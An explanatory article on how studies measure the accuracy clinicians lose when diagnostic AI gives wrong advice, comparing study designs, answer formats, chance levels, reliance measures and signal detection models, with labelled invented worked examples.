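# Comparing accuracy losses from wrong AI advice across medical specialties: task format and chance levels

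## What a wrong-AI accuracy loss measures

Diagnostic AI systems analyse a medical image, a heart tracing or a set of case notes and suggest a finding to a clinician, who makes the decision. Some suggestions are wrong, and clinicians follow some of the wrong ones. Researchers call the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion automation bias. To measure its effect, they give clinicians a set of cases that includes some on which the AI output is incorrect, called wrong-AI cases. The wrong-AI accuracy loss is how far accuracy falls on those cases. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies. Ten of them examined the effect of incorrect advice, and in nine of those it lowered clinicians' performance.

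The size of the loss is much less settled. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, very experienced radiologists chose the correct category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, for 82.3% of mammograms when a purported AI system suggested the right category and 45.5% when it suggested a wrong one, a fall of 36.8 points. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler showed faulty AI output to 155 people diagnosing skin lesions from images. The median loss was 6.3 points, even though some of these raters had less than a year of experience. Whether these figures mean that mammography readers are almost six times as easy to mislead depends on which two accuracy levels each team compared.

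### Reader studies and reference standards

Both figures come from reader studies, in which clinicians (the readers) interpret a fixed set of cases for a specified clinical task and researchers score their answers. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, studies of imaging AI typically have two arms, one where readers see only the images and one where they also see the AI output. Researchers usually take the cases from archives and often include a far higher proportion of diseased cases than clinicians would see in practice. Readers may get no patient history. These choices make the effect of the AI easier to detect but make the study less realistic.

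Researchers also control how often the AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues attached wrong suggestions to 12 of 40 mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish study of ear infections, did so for 3 of 21 images. A wrong-AI accuracy loss therefore measures the effect of wrong advice, not how often the AI gives it. In the Swedish study, readers' accuracy with the AI fell on the three images with wrong suggestions but rose from 64% to 75% over all 21 images.

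The score depends on an answer key, called the reference standard. For mammograms, the key can be quite solid. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, pathology confirmed the cancers and two years of normal follow-up confirmed the healthy cases. Other studies rely on expert opinion. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs, and counted a finding as present when at least half of 10 to 13 earlier radiologists had marked it. Those radiologists agreed only weakly with one another, so some of the AI's "errors" may be errors in the key, and a reader who sensibly agrees with the AI is then counted as misled. Fogliato and colleagues therefore examined the effect of wrong advice only on findings where they expected little disagreement.

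### Percentage points and percent

A percentage-point drop is the starting value minus the final value, while a percent drop divides that difference by the starting value. The very experienced mammography readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a drop of 36.8 percentage points, or about 45 percent. *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, an article in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, reported the 36.8-point drop as a decline of over 36 percent.

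A newer mammography study shows how much the two scales can differ. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham looked at cancers that a commercial AI tool had missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported in July 2026 that median sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, a drop of 32 points, or 45 percent. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, wrote that unassisted radiologists had a 32 percent higher sensitivity, but 71 is 82 percent higher than 39.

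Journal papers also sometimes write percentage points as percentages. Tschandl and colleagues report their median loss as "−6.3%", but this is a difference between two accuracies, so the unit is percentage points. They also describe a rise from 63.6% to 77.0% as an increase of 13.3%.

### Three comparisons under one name

Studies use at least three different subtractions to arrive at a loss.

The comparison that takes the least work is *correct against wrong advice*. Readers go through one set of cases with AI advice, and researchers compare their accuracy where the AI was right with their accuracy where it was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues used this design. It requires no unaided readings, but the two accuracies come from different cases, and the accuracy with correct advice already includes any help that advice gave.

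To compare wrong advice with no advice, readers interpret the same cases twice, once alone and once with the AI's incorrect output, so differences in case difficulty don't bias the comparison. The two readings need a gap between them so that readers don't remember the cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* gives the usual interval as a month or more, and Chen's team waited six weeks.

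In a *before-and-after* comparison, the reader records an answer, sees the AI output, and may then revise the answer. Tschandl and colleagues used this design. It also holds the cases fixed, and it lets researchers see every individual change of mind. Its drawback is that the reader has already committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

The invented figures below show how much the choice matters. Ten readers review the same 100 cases in three widely spaced sessions. The AI is right on 80 cases and wrong on the other 20, which happen to be harder.

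| Invented data: average accuracy | 80 cases, AI right | 20 cases, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1: no AI | 75% | 60% |
| Session 2: AI visible from the start | 90% | 40% |
| Session 3: first answer, before the AI output appears | 75% | 60% |
| Session 3: final answer, after the AI output appears | 85% | 50% |

The accuracy loss is 50 points (90 minus 40) when wrong advice is compared with correct advice, using session 2 alone. It is 20 points (60 minus 40) when wrong advice is compared with no advice, and 10 points (60 minus 50) when readers' accuracy is compared before and after they see the wrong advice in session 3. The readers, cases and AI are the same in all three comparisons.

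Wrong advice accounts for only 20 points of the 50-point accuracy gap between the 80 cases with correct AI advice and the 20 with wrong advice. Correct advice raised accuracy on the 80 cases by 15 points, and the 20 wrong-AI cases were 15 points harder even without advice.

Real data show a similar pattern. Hedman and colleagues had 259 primary care physicians and medical students judge 21 eardrum images, first alone and then, straight afterwards and in a new order, with a made-up AI. With the AI, accuracy was 83% on the 18 images with correct advice and 25% on the three with wrong advice, a gap of 58 points. Without it, the same people had scored 67% and 41% respectively on the same two sets of images. So 16 of the 58 points came from the benefit of correct advice, 26 from the greater difficulty of the three images, and 16 from the loss caused by wrong advice. The researchers warned that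 the difference in difficulty could inflate their measure of automation bias. Three images are also very few for any estimate, though this does not affect the arithmetic.

Some weaker evidence also supports the smaller before-and-after figure in the invented table. Fogliato and colleagues showed 11 veterinary radiologists the AI output together with the X-ray, and asked eight others to record provisional answers before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 62% in the first group and 66% in the second. With so few readers, that four-point difference could easily be chance. The second group changed only 70 of its 10,560 provisional answers after seeing the AI output, which is stronger evidence than the difference in accuracy.

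Before-and-after studies can report either the net change in accuracy or the harmful switches, which are changes from a correct unaided answer to an incorrect one after seeing the AI output. On the three wrong-AI images, the Swedish participants gave 777 answers in the first round, and 322 were right. They switched 174 of those 322 (54%) to wrong answers. They also changed 44 answers from wrong to right, so the net loss was 130 correct answers, or about 17 percentage points across all 777.

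*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a 7% automation bias rate among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The rate counts correct independent judgments that wrong advice overturned, without subtracting the judgments that improved. It therefore measures something different from the median net loss of 6.3 points for skin lesions, although the numbers are similar.

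The AI doesn't cause every harmful switch either, because people sometimes change their minds when they see an image a second time. On the 18 images with correct advice, Hedman's participants started with the right answer 3,132 times and switched to a wrong one 284 times, about 9%, even though the AI's advice matched their first answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones after AI support, and in 33 of the 46 the AI had matched their first answer. People presumably change their minds this way in some wrong-AI cases too.

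The 36.8-point loss in mammography is the same kind of measure as the 50 in the table and the 58 from the Swedish study, while the 6.3-point loss for skin lesions is the same kind as the 10 and the 17. For a single group of readers looking at eardrums, the two methods can give results that differ by a factor of more than three, so the method alone may explain a large part of the sixfold gap. The two figures are therefore not good evidence that mammography readers are more easily misled.

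It gives no reason to rule it out either. Diagnostic Imaging noted that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged they had not compared their results with reading without AI. Without that baseline, nobody can work out how much of the 36.8 points is due to wrong advice. Chen's 32 points are a better guide because they come from the same cases read with and without the AI, and they are still far above 6.3. But they are based on ten readers and 14 cancers that the AI missed, and they measure only sensitivity, whereas the skin-lesion raters had to choose the right diagnosis from seven.

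### Four answer formats

That last difference is in the answer format. Studies of wrong AI advice use four main formats, and each has a different definition of an error.

In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, three radiologists decided whether CT scans showed an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's largest artery. A yes-or-no question like this has only one wrong answer, so a reader who rejects an incorrect AI output is automatically right. Researchers usually report sensitivity separately from specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers call healthy), because a missed dissection and a false alarm have very different consequences.

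When a task offers several possible diagnoses, a reader can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. The skin-lesion raters chose among seven diagnoses, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and ordinary moles. In the otoendoscopy study, clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation 104 times, and in 14 of those cases their final diagnosis was neither their own first answer nor the AI's.

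In mammography, radiologists assign a BI-RADS category, which is an ordered grade. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the category helps doctors decide on the next steps in care but is not itself a diagnosis. The categories express rising suspicion of cancer, so an answer can be slightly wrong or badly wrong, but a plain accuracy figure scores a miss by one category the same as a miss by three. The tumour-cell estimates in Aubreville's experiment are an extreme case, because the scale is so fine that researchers must decide how close an estimate has to be before it counts as correct.

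In free-text tasks, clinicians state a diagnosis in their own words, and someone judges whether it matches the reference standard. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three independent adjudicators reviewed the physicians' diagnoses. The main measure was top-3 accuracy, which gives credit when the correct diagnosis is among the first three. Physicians met that standard in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. This measure can miss harm from wrong advice, because a physician who adds the AI's mistaken suggestion still gets credit if the correct diagnosis stays in the top three.

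## How the number of possible answers changes the size of a loss

Suppose three groups of clinicians are equally knowledgeable and equally willing to take wrong advice. One group answers yes or no, another picks one of seven diagnoses, and a third writes a diagnosis in its own words. Wrong AI advice will still lower their accuracy by different amounts, because the chance of a lucky guess depends on the answer format. A simple model gives the size of the difference.

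### Guessing and deference

In the model, a reader knows the right answer in a share *s* of the cases. In the rest, the reader guesses evenly among *k* possible answers, and one guess in *k* is right. Unaided accuracy is therefore

p = s + (1 − s)/k

The AI then shows a wrong answer on every case. The reader switches to the AI's answer at a fixed rate *d*, the deference rate, whether they knew the answer or guessed it. Switching lowers accuracy only when the reader's own answer was right, so accuracy falls from p to (1 − d)p, a loss of d × p.

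Suppose readers know the answer in 60% of cases and defer 30% of the time. Out of 100 yes-or-no cases, a reader gets 60 right by knowing the answer and 20 by guessing, then loses 30% of those 80. With seven possible answers, the reader gets only 5.7 right by guessing. In the model, free text has unlimited possible answers, so nobody guesses the right diagnosis.

| Model with s = 0.6 and d = 0.3 | Two answers | Seven answers | Free text |
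|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 56.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% |
| Loss if readers defer on all cases alike | 24.0 points | 19.7 points | 18.0 points |
| Loss if readers defer only when guessing | 6.0 points | 1.7 points | 0 points |

The last row describes a more stubborn reader, who keeps every answer they know and defers only on guesses, so the loss is d(1 − s)/k. In every column, this loss is 18 points smaller than the less stubborn reader's, because that reader also gives up known answers. The format changes only the number of lucky guesses at risk.

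If knowledge and deference are the same in both tasks, a yes-or-no task can produce at most 3.5 times the loss of a seven-way task, because one guess in two is right instead of one in seven. The ratio reaches 3.5 only when all the right answers at risk are guesses. When readers defer on all cases alike, the ratio in the example is 1.2. The mammography loss is almost six times the skin-lesion loss, so the task format alone could not account for that gap even if BI-RADS had only two categories.

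Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the same expression in a model of two-way decisions. Their formula adds the probabilities of three ways to end with a right answer: the human and the AI are both right, the human is right and rejects wrong advice, or the human is wrong and accepts right advice. When the AI is wrong, only the second is possible, and its term reduces to (1 − d)p. They also found that across ten datasets, four of them medical, people whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 80% of the time, so d is about 0.2.

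### Why chance is not a floor

Someone guessing without advice scores about 50% on yes-or-no questions and about 14% on questions with seven options. Wrong advice can reduce accuracy below these chance levels, because a reader who always follows it scores zero regardless of the number of options.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give a general example of ten yes-or-no decisions on which the AI is right seven times. Someone who follows all the advice gets 70%, the AI's own accuracy, and someone who overrides all of it gets 30%. On a set made up only of cases where the AI is wrong, someone who follows all the advice scores zero, as the AI does. A score of 40% on such a set could equally come from slightly unlucky guessing or from a skilled reader who is 80% accurate unaided and defers to the AI half the time.

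When the AI is wrong on every case in a set, a reader who overrides all of its answers scores 100% in a two-way task, even with no medical knowledge. In a seven-way task, a reader who rejects the AI's answer and guesses among the other six raises their chance of being right only from 14.3% to 16.7%. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues could calculate how many overrides were correct in two experiments with two-way decisions, but not in a third, in which people sorted everyday images into several classes.

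So a doubtful reader has more to lose, but also more to gain, when there are only two possible answers. Suppose that on cases they don't know, readers recognise the advice as wrong 20% of the time, defer to it 30% of the time and guess as before the other 50%. On cases they do know, they still defer 30% of the time. The loss is now 20.0 points with two answers and 19.5 with seven, compared with the earlier gap of 4.3 points. If readers recognise wrong advice 30% of the time instead, the loss is smaller with two answers (18.0 points) than with seven (19.4). Which format has the larger loss therefore depends on how often readers can tell that the AI is wrong without knowing the right answer. A chest X-ray reader may well be able to do this when the AI marks an obvious skin fold as a tumour.

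### Errors that match the AI's by coincidence

Some readers would have given the AI's wrong answer without ever seeing it. In a yes-or-no task there is only one way to be wrong, so every unaided error on a wrong-AI case matches the AI's. The expected share of these coincident errors is 1 − p. With *k* answers there are k − 1 wrong ones, and the AI shows one of them. If readers' errors spread evenly over all the wrong answers, the expected share is

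(1 − p)/(k − 1)

In the worked example this gives 20% of cases for two answers, 5.7% for seven and practically none for free text.

Simple agreement is a poor measure of the AI's influence because readers sometimes make the same error on their own. In the model, two-way readers agree with the AI's wrong advice on 44% of cases, but they would have given the same answer on 20% without it. Free-text readers agree on 30%, all because of the advice. Comparing only the agreement figures would make the two-way readers seem more easily led, although both groups defer to the AI at the same rate.

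In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was wrong on 25% of trials. Participants overrode wrong advice on 9.7% of all trials, so they gave the AI's wrong answer on the other 15.3%, which is 61% of the trials where the AI was wrong. This 61% is not a deference rate, because it includes participants who would have made the same error alone. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, make this criticism of several common reliance measures, which compare the final decision with the advice and ignore what the person thought beforehand.

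Counting how often readers switch to the AI's wrong answer avoids that problem but creates another. In the model, they switch on 24.0% of two-way cases, 28.3% of seven-way cases and 30.0% of free-text cases. The rate rises with the number of possible answers because readers and the AI initially disagree more often. The accuracy loss falls, however, because many of these switches replace one wrong answer with another. Studies that report switches can therefore rank the same formats in the opposite order from studies that report lost accuracy.

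### The same losses on other scales

Researchers often convert results to a common scale to compare different tasks. The table does this for readers who defer to the AI equally on all cases.

| Model with s = 0.6 and d = 0.3 | Two answers | Seven answers | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in percentage points | 24.0 | 19.7 | 18.0 |
| Relative loss | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Odds ratio, unaided against wrong advice | 3.14 | 2.25 | 2.07 |
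| Chance-corrected accuracy, unaided | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy, wrong advice | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Chance-corrected loss | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

*Relative loss* is the percent drop from unaided accuracy. The loss is d × p, so dividing it by unaided accuracy (p) leaves the deferral rate (d), which doesn't depend on the task format. This works only if readers defer at the same rate whether they know the answer or are guessing. If they defer only when guessing, the relative losses differ by format, at 7.5%, 2.6% and zero. Calculating relative loss also requires unaided accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong.

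The *odds* of a right answer are the number of right answers per wrong one. For two-way readers, the odds fall from 4 to 1 (80% against 20%) to about 1.27 to 1 (56% against 44%), and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.14. For free-text readers, they fall from 1.5 to 0.72, a ratio of 2.07. Papers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, the usual statistical method for right-or-wrong outcomes, produces them. But an odds ratio depends on the starting accuracy as well as on the deference rate, so here it would make two-way readers look considerably more susceptible than free-text readers, even though both groups defer at the same rate.

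*Chance correction* rescales accuracy so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one:

(accuracy − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

For unaided readers, the correction for chance removes lucky guesses and correctly gives 0.60, the share of cases they know, in all three formats. It is a problem for the loss, however, because subtracting 1/k from both accuracies doesn't change the difference between them, and only the division by 1 − 1/k has an effect. That division doubles the loss for two answers, multiplies it by 7/6 for seven and leaves it unchanged for free text. Readers choosing between two answers already had the largest loss, a third larger than that of free-text readers, and the correction makes it 2.7 times as large.

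The correction for chance goes wrong because it assumes that readers who don't know the answer pick each option equally often. Readers who defer to wrong advice do worse than that. A reader who always follows wrong advice gets every answer wrong in any format, but their corrected score is −1 with two possible answers, −0.17 with seven and 0 with free text.

Chance correction would help if wrong advice confused readers without persuading them. Suppose that 30% of the time when readers know the answer, the advice unsettles them so much that they guess at random among all the options. Known answers then fall from 60% to 42% of cases. The raw losses are 9.0 percentage points for two answers, 15.4 for seven and 18.0 for free text, because confused readers choosing between two answers still get half of those cases right by luck. Corrected for chance, the loss is 0.18 in each format. Chance correction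 also helps when comparing only how well unaided readers do at tasks with different numbers of options. Before applying it to a loss from wrong AI advice, a researcher would have to show that misled readers spread their answers across the options, and the evidence for deference suggests that they converge on the AI's answer.

Campagner and colleagues apply a related correction to reliance itself. They estimate how often people would appear to rely on advice appropriately by luck, then rescale the observed figure so that luck counts as zero. In one of their datasets, 12 radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Their corrected score was −0.59, far worse than chance, although their odds of a right answer improved slightly with the AI. The score was so low because the scoring rule credits a radiologist who was right and had the AI's agreement only if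 the radiologist's confidence then rose, and the chance model assumes that confidence rises half the time. Every chance correction relies on an assumption about how an uninformed person would behave, and a bad assumption can make competent readers score very poorly. Weighted kappa, used for ordered grades, relies on a different assumption. Measures from signal detection theory instead separate the ability to tell cases apart from the tendency to say yes.

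### Relative self-reliance

If the deference rate is what matters, researchers can try to measure it directly. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for before-and-after studies:

- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers cases on which the person was first right and the AI wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.
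- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the counterpart for correct advice. It covers cases on which the person was first wrong and the AI right, and it is the share in which the person changed to the right answer.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Schemmer and colleagues also do not count it as reliance if the person ends up with an answer that neither had given before.

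If readers defer at the same rate, d, whether or not they are guessing, RSR equals 1 − d, so it is 70% in all three formats of the worked example. Like relative loss, though, RSR varies with the format if readers defer only when guessing. It is then 92.5% for two possible answers, 97.4% for seven and 100% for free text.

The two measures also differ in real data. In the Swedish eardrum study, RSR was 46%, which implies a relative loss of 54%. The net relative loss was 40%, because it also counts the wrong answers that participants corrected, which RSR leaves out.

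Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on exactly half of the reviews, by design. Among participants who saw the advice without an explanation, RSR was 71.9% and RAIR was 29.6%. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time and a wrong answer for right advice 30% of the time, so they hardly distinguished between good and bad advice.

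These figures provide a check on the deference model. Participants' unaided accuracy was 55.5%. If it was the same on reviews where the AI was right as on those where it was wrong, wrong advice should have lowered accuracy by 15.6 points on its half of the reviews and right advice should have raised it by 13.2 points on the other half. That gives an overall accuracy of 54.3%, compared with the observed 53.9%. The fit is worse for the group that also saw explanations, with a predicted accuracy of 54.6% and an observed accuracy of 56.3%.

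Campagner and colleagues object that RSR uses little of the data because it counts only cases with a right first answer and wrong advice. They prefer an odds ratio that compares the number of misled decisions with the number of correct refusals and uses all decisions in the sample, including those with correct advice. But the additional cases carry no information about how people respond to wrong advice, and they make the result depend on how often the AI was wrong. In the two-way example, with identical reader behavior, the odds ratio is 0.25 if the sample contains only wrong-AI cases and 0.40 if these make up a fifth of it. RSR is 70% in both samples, although it may be less precise.

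A deeper problem for multi-way tasks is that Campagner and colleagues' framework sorts decisions into eight patterns based only on whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong. These patterns fully describe a decision between two possible answers, but with seven, "wrong, wrong, wrong" could mean that the reader agreed with the AI from the start, switched to the AI's error, kept a different error or moved to a new one. RSR avoids this ambiguity because it starts from a right answer, but it still counts readers as having relied on the AI when they abandon that answer for one the AI didn't suggest.

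Researchers have not settled on a single measure of appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it objectively and found the definitions still fragmented. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so there is little experience using these measures with clinicians.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

All the measures so far treat following wrong advice as a failure. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that a reader can't know in advance whether the advice is right, and can only judge whether the AI is more likely to be right than they are. If it is, following the advice is the correct decision, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. A right-or-wrong count also gives mistakes the same weight whether the reader and the AI were about equally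 reliable or the reader had every reason to trust their own judgement.

Guo and colleagues replace the count with a comparison against an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the reader's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how reliable each answer is in such cases, and picks the one more likely to be right. The invented data below cover 100 yes-or-no cases on which a reader and an AI disagree.

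| Invented data | AI right | Reader right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 sharp images | 54 | 6 |
| 40 blurred images | 16 | 24 |

Someone who must choose one adviser for all cases should choose the AI and will get 70 right, which is the *rational baseline*. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp images and the reader on blurred ones, and gets 54 + 24 = 78 right, which is the *rational benchmark*. Combining the AI and the reader can therefore add at most 8 correct cases over using the AI alone.

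The ideal decision-maker still follows wrong advice on six sharp images. It keeps the right answer in 24 of the 30 cases the reader initially got right, so its RSR is 80%. A real reader could reach an RSR of 100% only by luck or by rejecting the AI so often that overall accuracy suffered.

A reader's *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which they follow the AI, and for the ideal policy it is 60%. A reader who also follows the AI on 60 cases, but picks them at random, can expect only 54 right answers. This reader follows the AI as often as the ideal policy does but loses 24 cases by following it on the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues call this *discrimination loss*. A reader who always follows the AI gets 70 right and loses 8 cases, all from following it too often, which is *reliance loss*. To compare studies, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 8 cases that combining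 could add.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, each with four possible answers. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused very little of the loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would probably not have helped much.

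Campagner and colleagues reply that this approach measures whether people adopt good advice but not whether they reject bad advice. That is a fair description of the reliance level alone, but discrimination loss rises when people accept the AI's answer even though their own was more likely to be right.

A more serious limit is that the framework allows only a choice between the reader's answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't suit continuous estimates, where people may choose a value in between. It also fits poorly with tasks that have several possible diagnoses, where clinicians can choose a third one, as some did in the otoendoscopy study.

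For accuracy losses from wrong AI advice, the objection concerns how the cases are selected. The losses are measured only on cases where the AI was wrong, which are the cases where following it didn't help. If the AI is very accurate, a large loss on those cases may result from a sensible policy of following its advice. The loss is still a valid measure of what wrong advice does to accuracy, but it is weak evidence that the clinicians behaved badly.

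### How well the assumptions hold

Few readers guess evenly among all the options, although the model assumes they do. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) took school science questions with four answers and kept only the correct one and the most plausible alternative. Anyone who could already rule out the other two was effectively choosing between two answers in the original questions. The same may be true of a list of seven skin diagnoses. If a reader can always narrow the list to three, unaided accuracy in the worked example rises from 65.7% to 73.3% and the loss from 19.7 to 22.0 points. If the AI's wrong answer is one of those three, coincident errors rise from 5.7% to 13.3%. In the formulas, *k* should therefore be the number of answers a reader seriously considers, which papers rarely report.

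The share of cases that readers know may also change with the format. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the same people, given the same information, predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, both as a probability and as a yes-or-no answer. With the AI's help, their probability estimates beat the human-only baseline, while their yes-or-no answers roughly matched it.

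A single deference rate is also too simple, because deference can depend on how the advice is presented. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower (95% confidence interval) when the AI illustrated its advice with examples than when it gave no explanation. Two studies can therefore find different losses because they present advice differently, even if they share a specialty and format. More able participants had a somewhat higher RSR on complex cases than on simple ones. This counts against the idea that people defer mainly when they are guessing, since guessing should be more common on complex cases. Berger and colleagues likewise found no systematic difference between high and low performers in their general readiness to take advice. Neither result settles whether an individual clinician treats a guess differently from a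 known answer, because the studies did not observe which answers were guesses.

How often people defer to wrong advice can't be inferred from how often they defer to advice overall. The hotel-review participants deferred to right and wrong advice almost equally often, but in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets people gave up a wrong answer for right advice 34% of the time and a right answer for wrong advice only 20% of the time. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode 39% of wrong advice and 28% of correct advice. Using an overall switching rate for *d* would overstate the loss wherever people have some ability to spot bad advice.

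The model also assumes that wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer. This means d × p counts only harmful switches, and the net loss can be smaller, as it was in the Swedish study. Berger and colleagues' data also suggest a smaller loss. The AI was wrong on about 23% of cases, and people disagreed with it on 13 of those 23 percentage points, so their unaided accuracy on those cases was about 57%. A deference rate of 20% should then lower accuracy by about 11 points, but their estimates imply a loss of only 5.3. Corrections after a second look could explain part of the difference, but some of the datasets compared different groups of people with and without advice, so the two figures need not match exactly.

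The formula for coincident errors assumes that human and AI mistakes are independent, and the evidence is clearest on this assumption. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the advice, decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. The second person sided with the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right, but 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. The two figures should be similar if people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, so cases that mislead the AI evidently also tend to mislead people.

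In studies that use an AI system's natural errors, readers' unaided accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong will therefore usually be lower than on the whole set, and readers will make the same errors as the AI more often than the formula predicts. Putting a reader's overall accuracy into d × p would then overstate the loss, and counting every match with a wrong AI as deference would overstate it further. Both unaided accuracy and the rate of matching errors have to be measured from unaided readings of the cases the AI got wrong.

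## Yes-or-no detection: missed findings and false alarms

When the answer is yes or no, a wrong AI answer is either a missed finding in a diseased patient or a false alarm in a healthy one. Clinicians who follow the wrong advice lose sensitivity in the first case and specificity in the second. Overall accuracy mixes the two effects in proportions that depend on which cases the researchers chose.

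### How the share of disease changes the loss

If π is the share of diseased cases in a set, then

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

and the accuracy loss is the same weighted average of the two separate losses. Suppose wrong advice lowers a reader's sensitivity from 85% to 55%, a loss of 30 points, and specificity from 90% to 85%, a loss of 5.

| Invented data | 50% diseased | 1% diseased |
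|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 87.5% | 89.95% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Accuracy loss | 17.5 points | 5.25 points |
| Extra missed diseases per 10,000 cases | 1,500 | 30 |
| Extra false alarms per 10,000 cases | 250 | 495 |

The reader is equally easy to mislead in both sets, but the accuracy loss is more than three times as large when half the cases are diseased. With 1% diseased, accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point even if the advice made the reader miss every diseased case.

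For a wrong-AI accuracy loss, π is the share of wrong-AI cases that have the disease, not the share in the whole set, so it equals the share of the AI's errors that are misses. Researchers can choose this share in a study, but in real screening nearly all AI errors are false alarms. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a review of seven studies of screening mammograms, put false alarms at 10.8% and missed cancers at 0.12% when the AI used its strictest threshold for flagging an image. That is about 90 false alarms for each missed cancer, so the 1% column is close to a screening AI's mix of errors.

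### Discrimination and willingness to say yes

A reader can miss more disease because they have become worse at telling diseased cases from healthy ones, or because they now want stronger evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies it to doctors deciding whether to refer patients for possible cancer. The doctor places each patient on an internal scale of need for referral. Patients who need referral score higher on average than those who don't, but the two groups overlap. The doctor refers everyone above a cut-off, called the criterion. Raising the criterion reduces both correct and unnecessary referrals.

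The usual model assumes that the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is d-prime (d′), which measures discrimination. The criterion, c, measures how willing the reader is to say yes. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* gives the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

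c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the reader does no better than guessing. Radiologists in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* had a fifth of a second to spot a nodule and reached a d′ of 0.74 and an accuracy of 63%. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to say yes, and a negative c means the reader is inclined to.

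| Invented reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy, 50% diseased | Accuracy, 1% diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Stricter criterion (d′ = 2, c = 0.5) | 69% | 93% | 81% | 93% |
| Poorer discrimination (d′ = 1, c = 0) | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Sensitivity falls by 15 points in both lower rows, so readers can't distinguish them in a study that reports only sensitivity. The stricter criterion lowers accuracy by 3 points when half the cases are diseased and raises it by 9 points when 1% are.

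These measures can mislead when the AI is wrong in every case in the set. Suppose a reader's discrimination (d′) stays at 2, but they raise their criterion to 0.5 when the AI reports no finding and lower it to −0.5 when it reports one. In wrong-AI cases, they then apply the strict criterion to every diseased patient and the lenient one to every healthy patient. Sensitivity and specificity are both 69%, as if d′ had halved. To test whether the reader really distinguishes cases less well, researchers have to compare diseased and healthy cases that came with the same AI output, which means including cases where the AI was right.

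Berger and colleagues instead apply signal detection to how people respond to advice. They count accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, so d′ measures how well people tell good advice from bad. Across their ten datasets, people accepted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. People therefore distinguished the two kinds of advice only weakly and were generally reluctant to change their answers.

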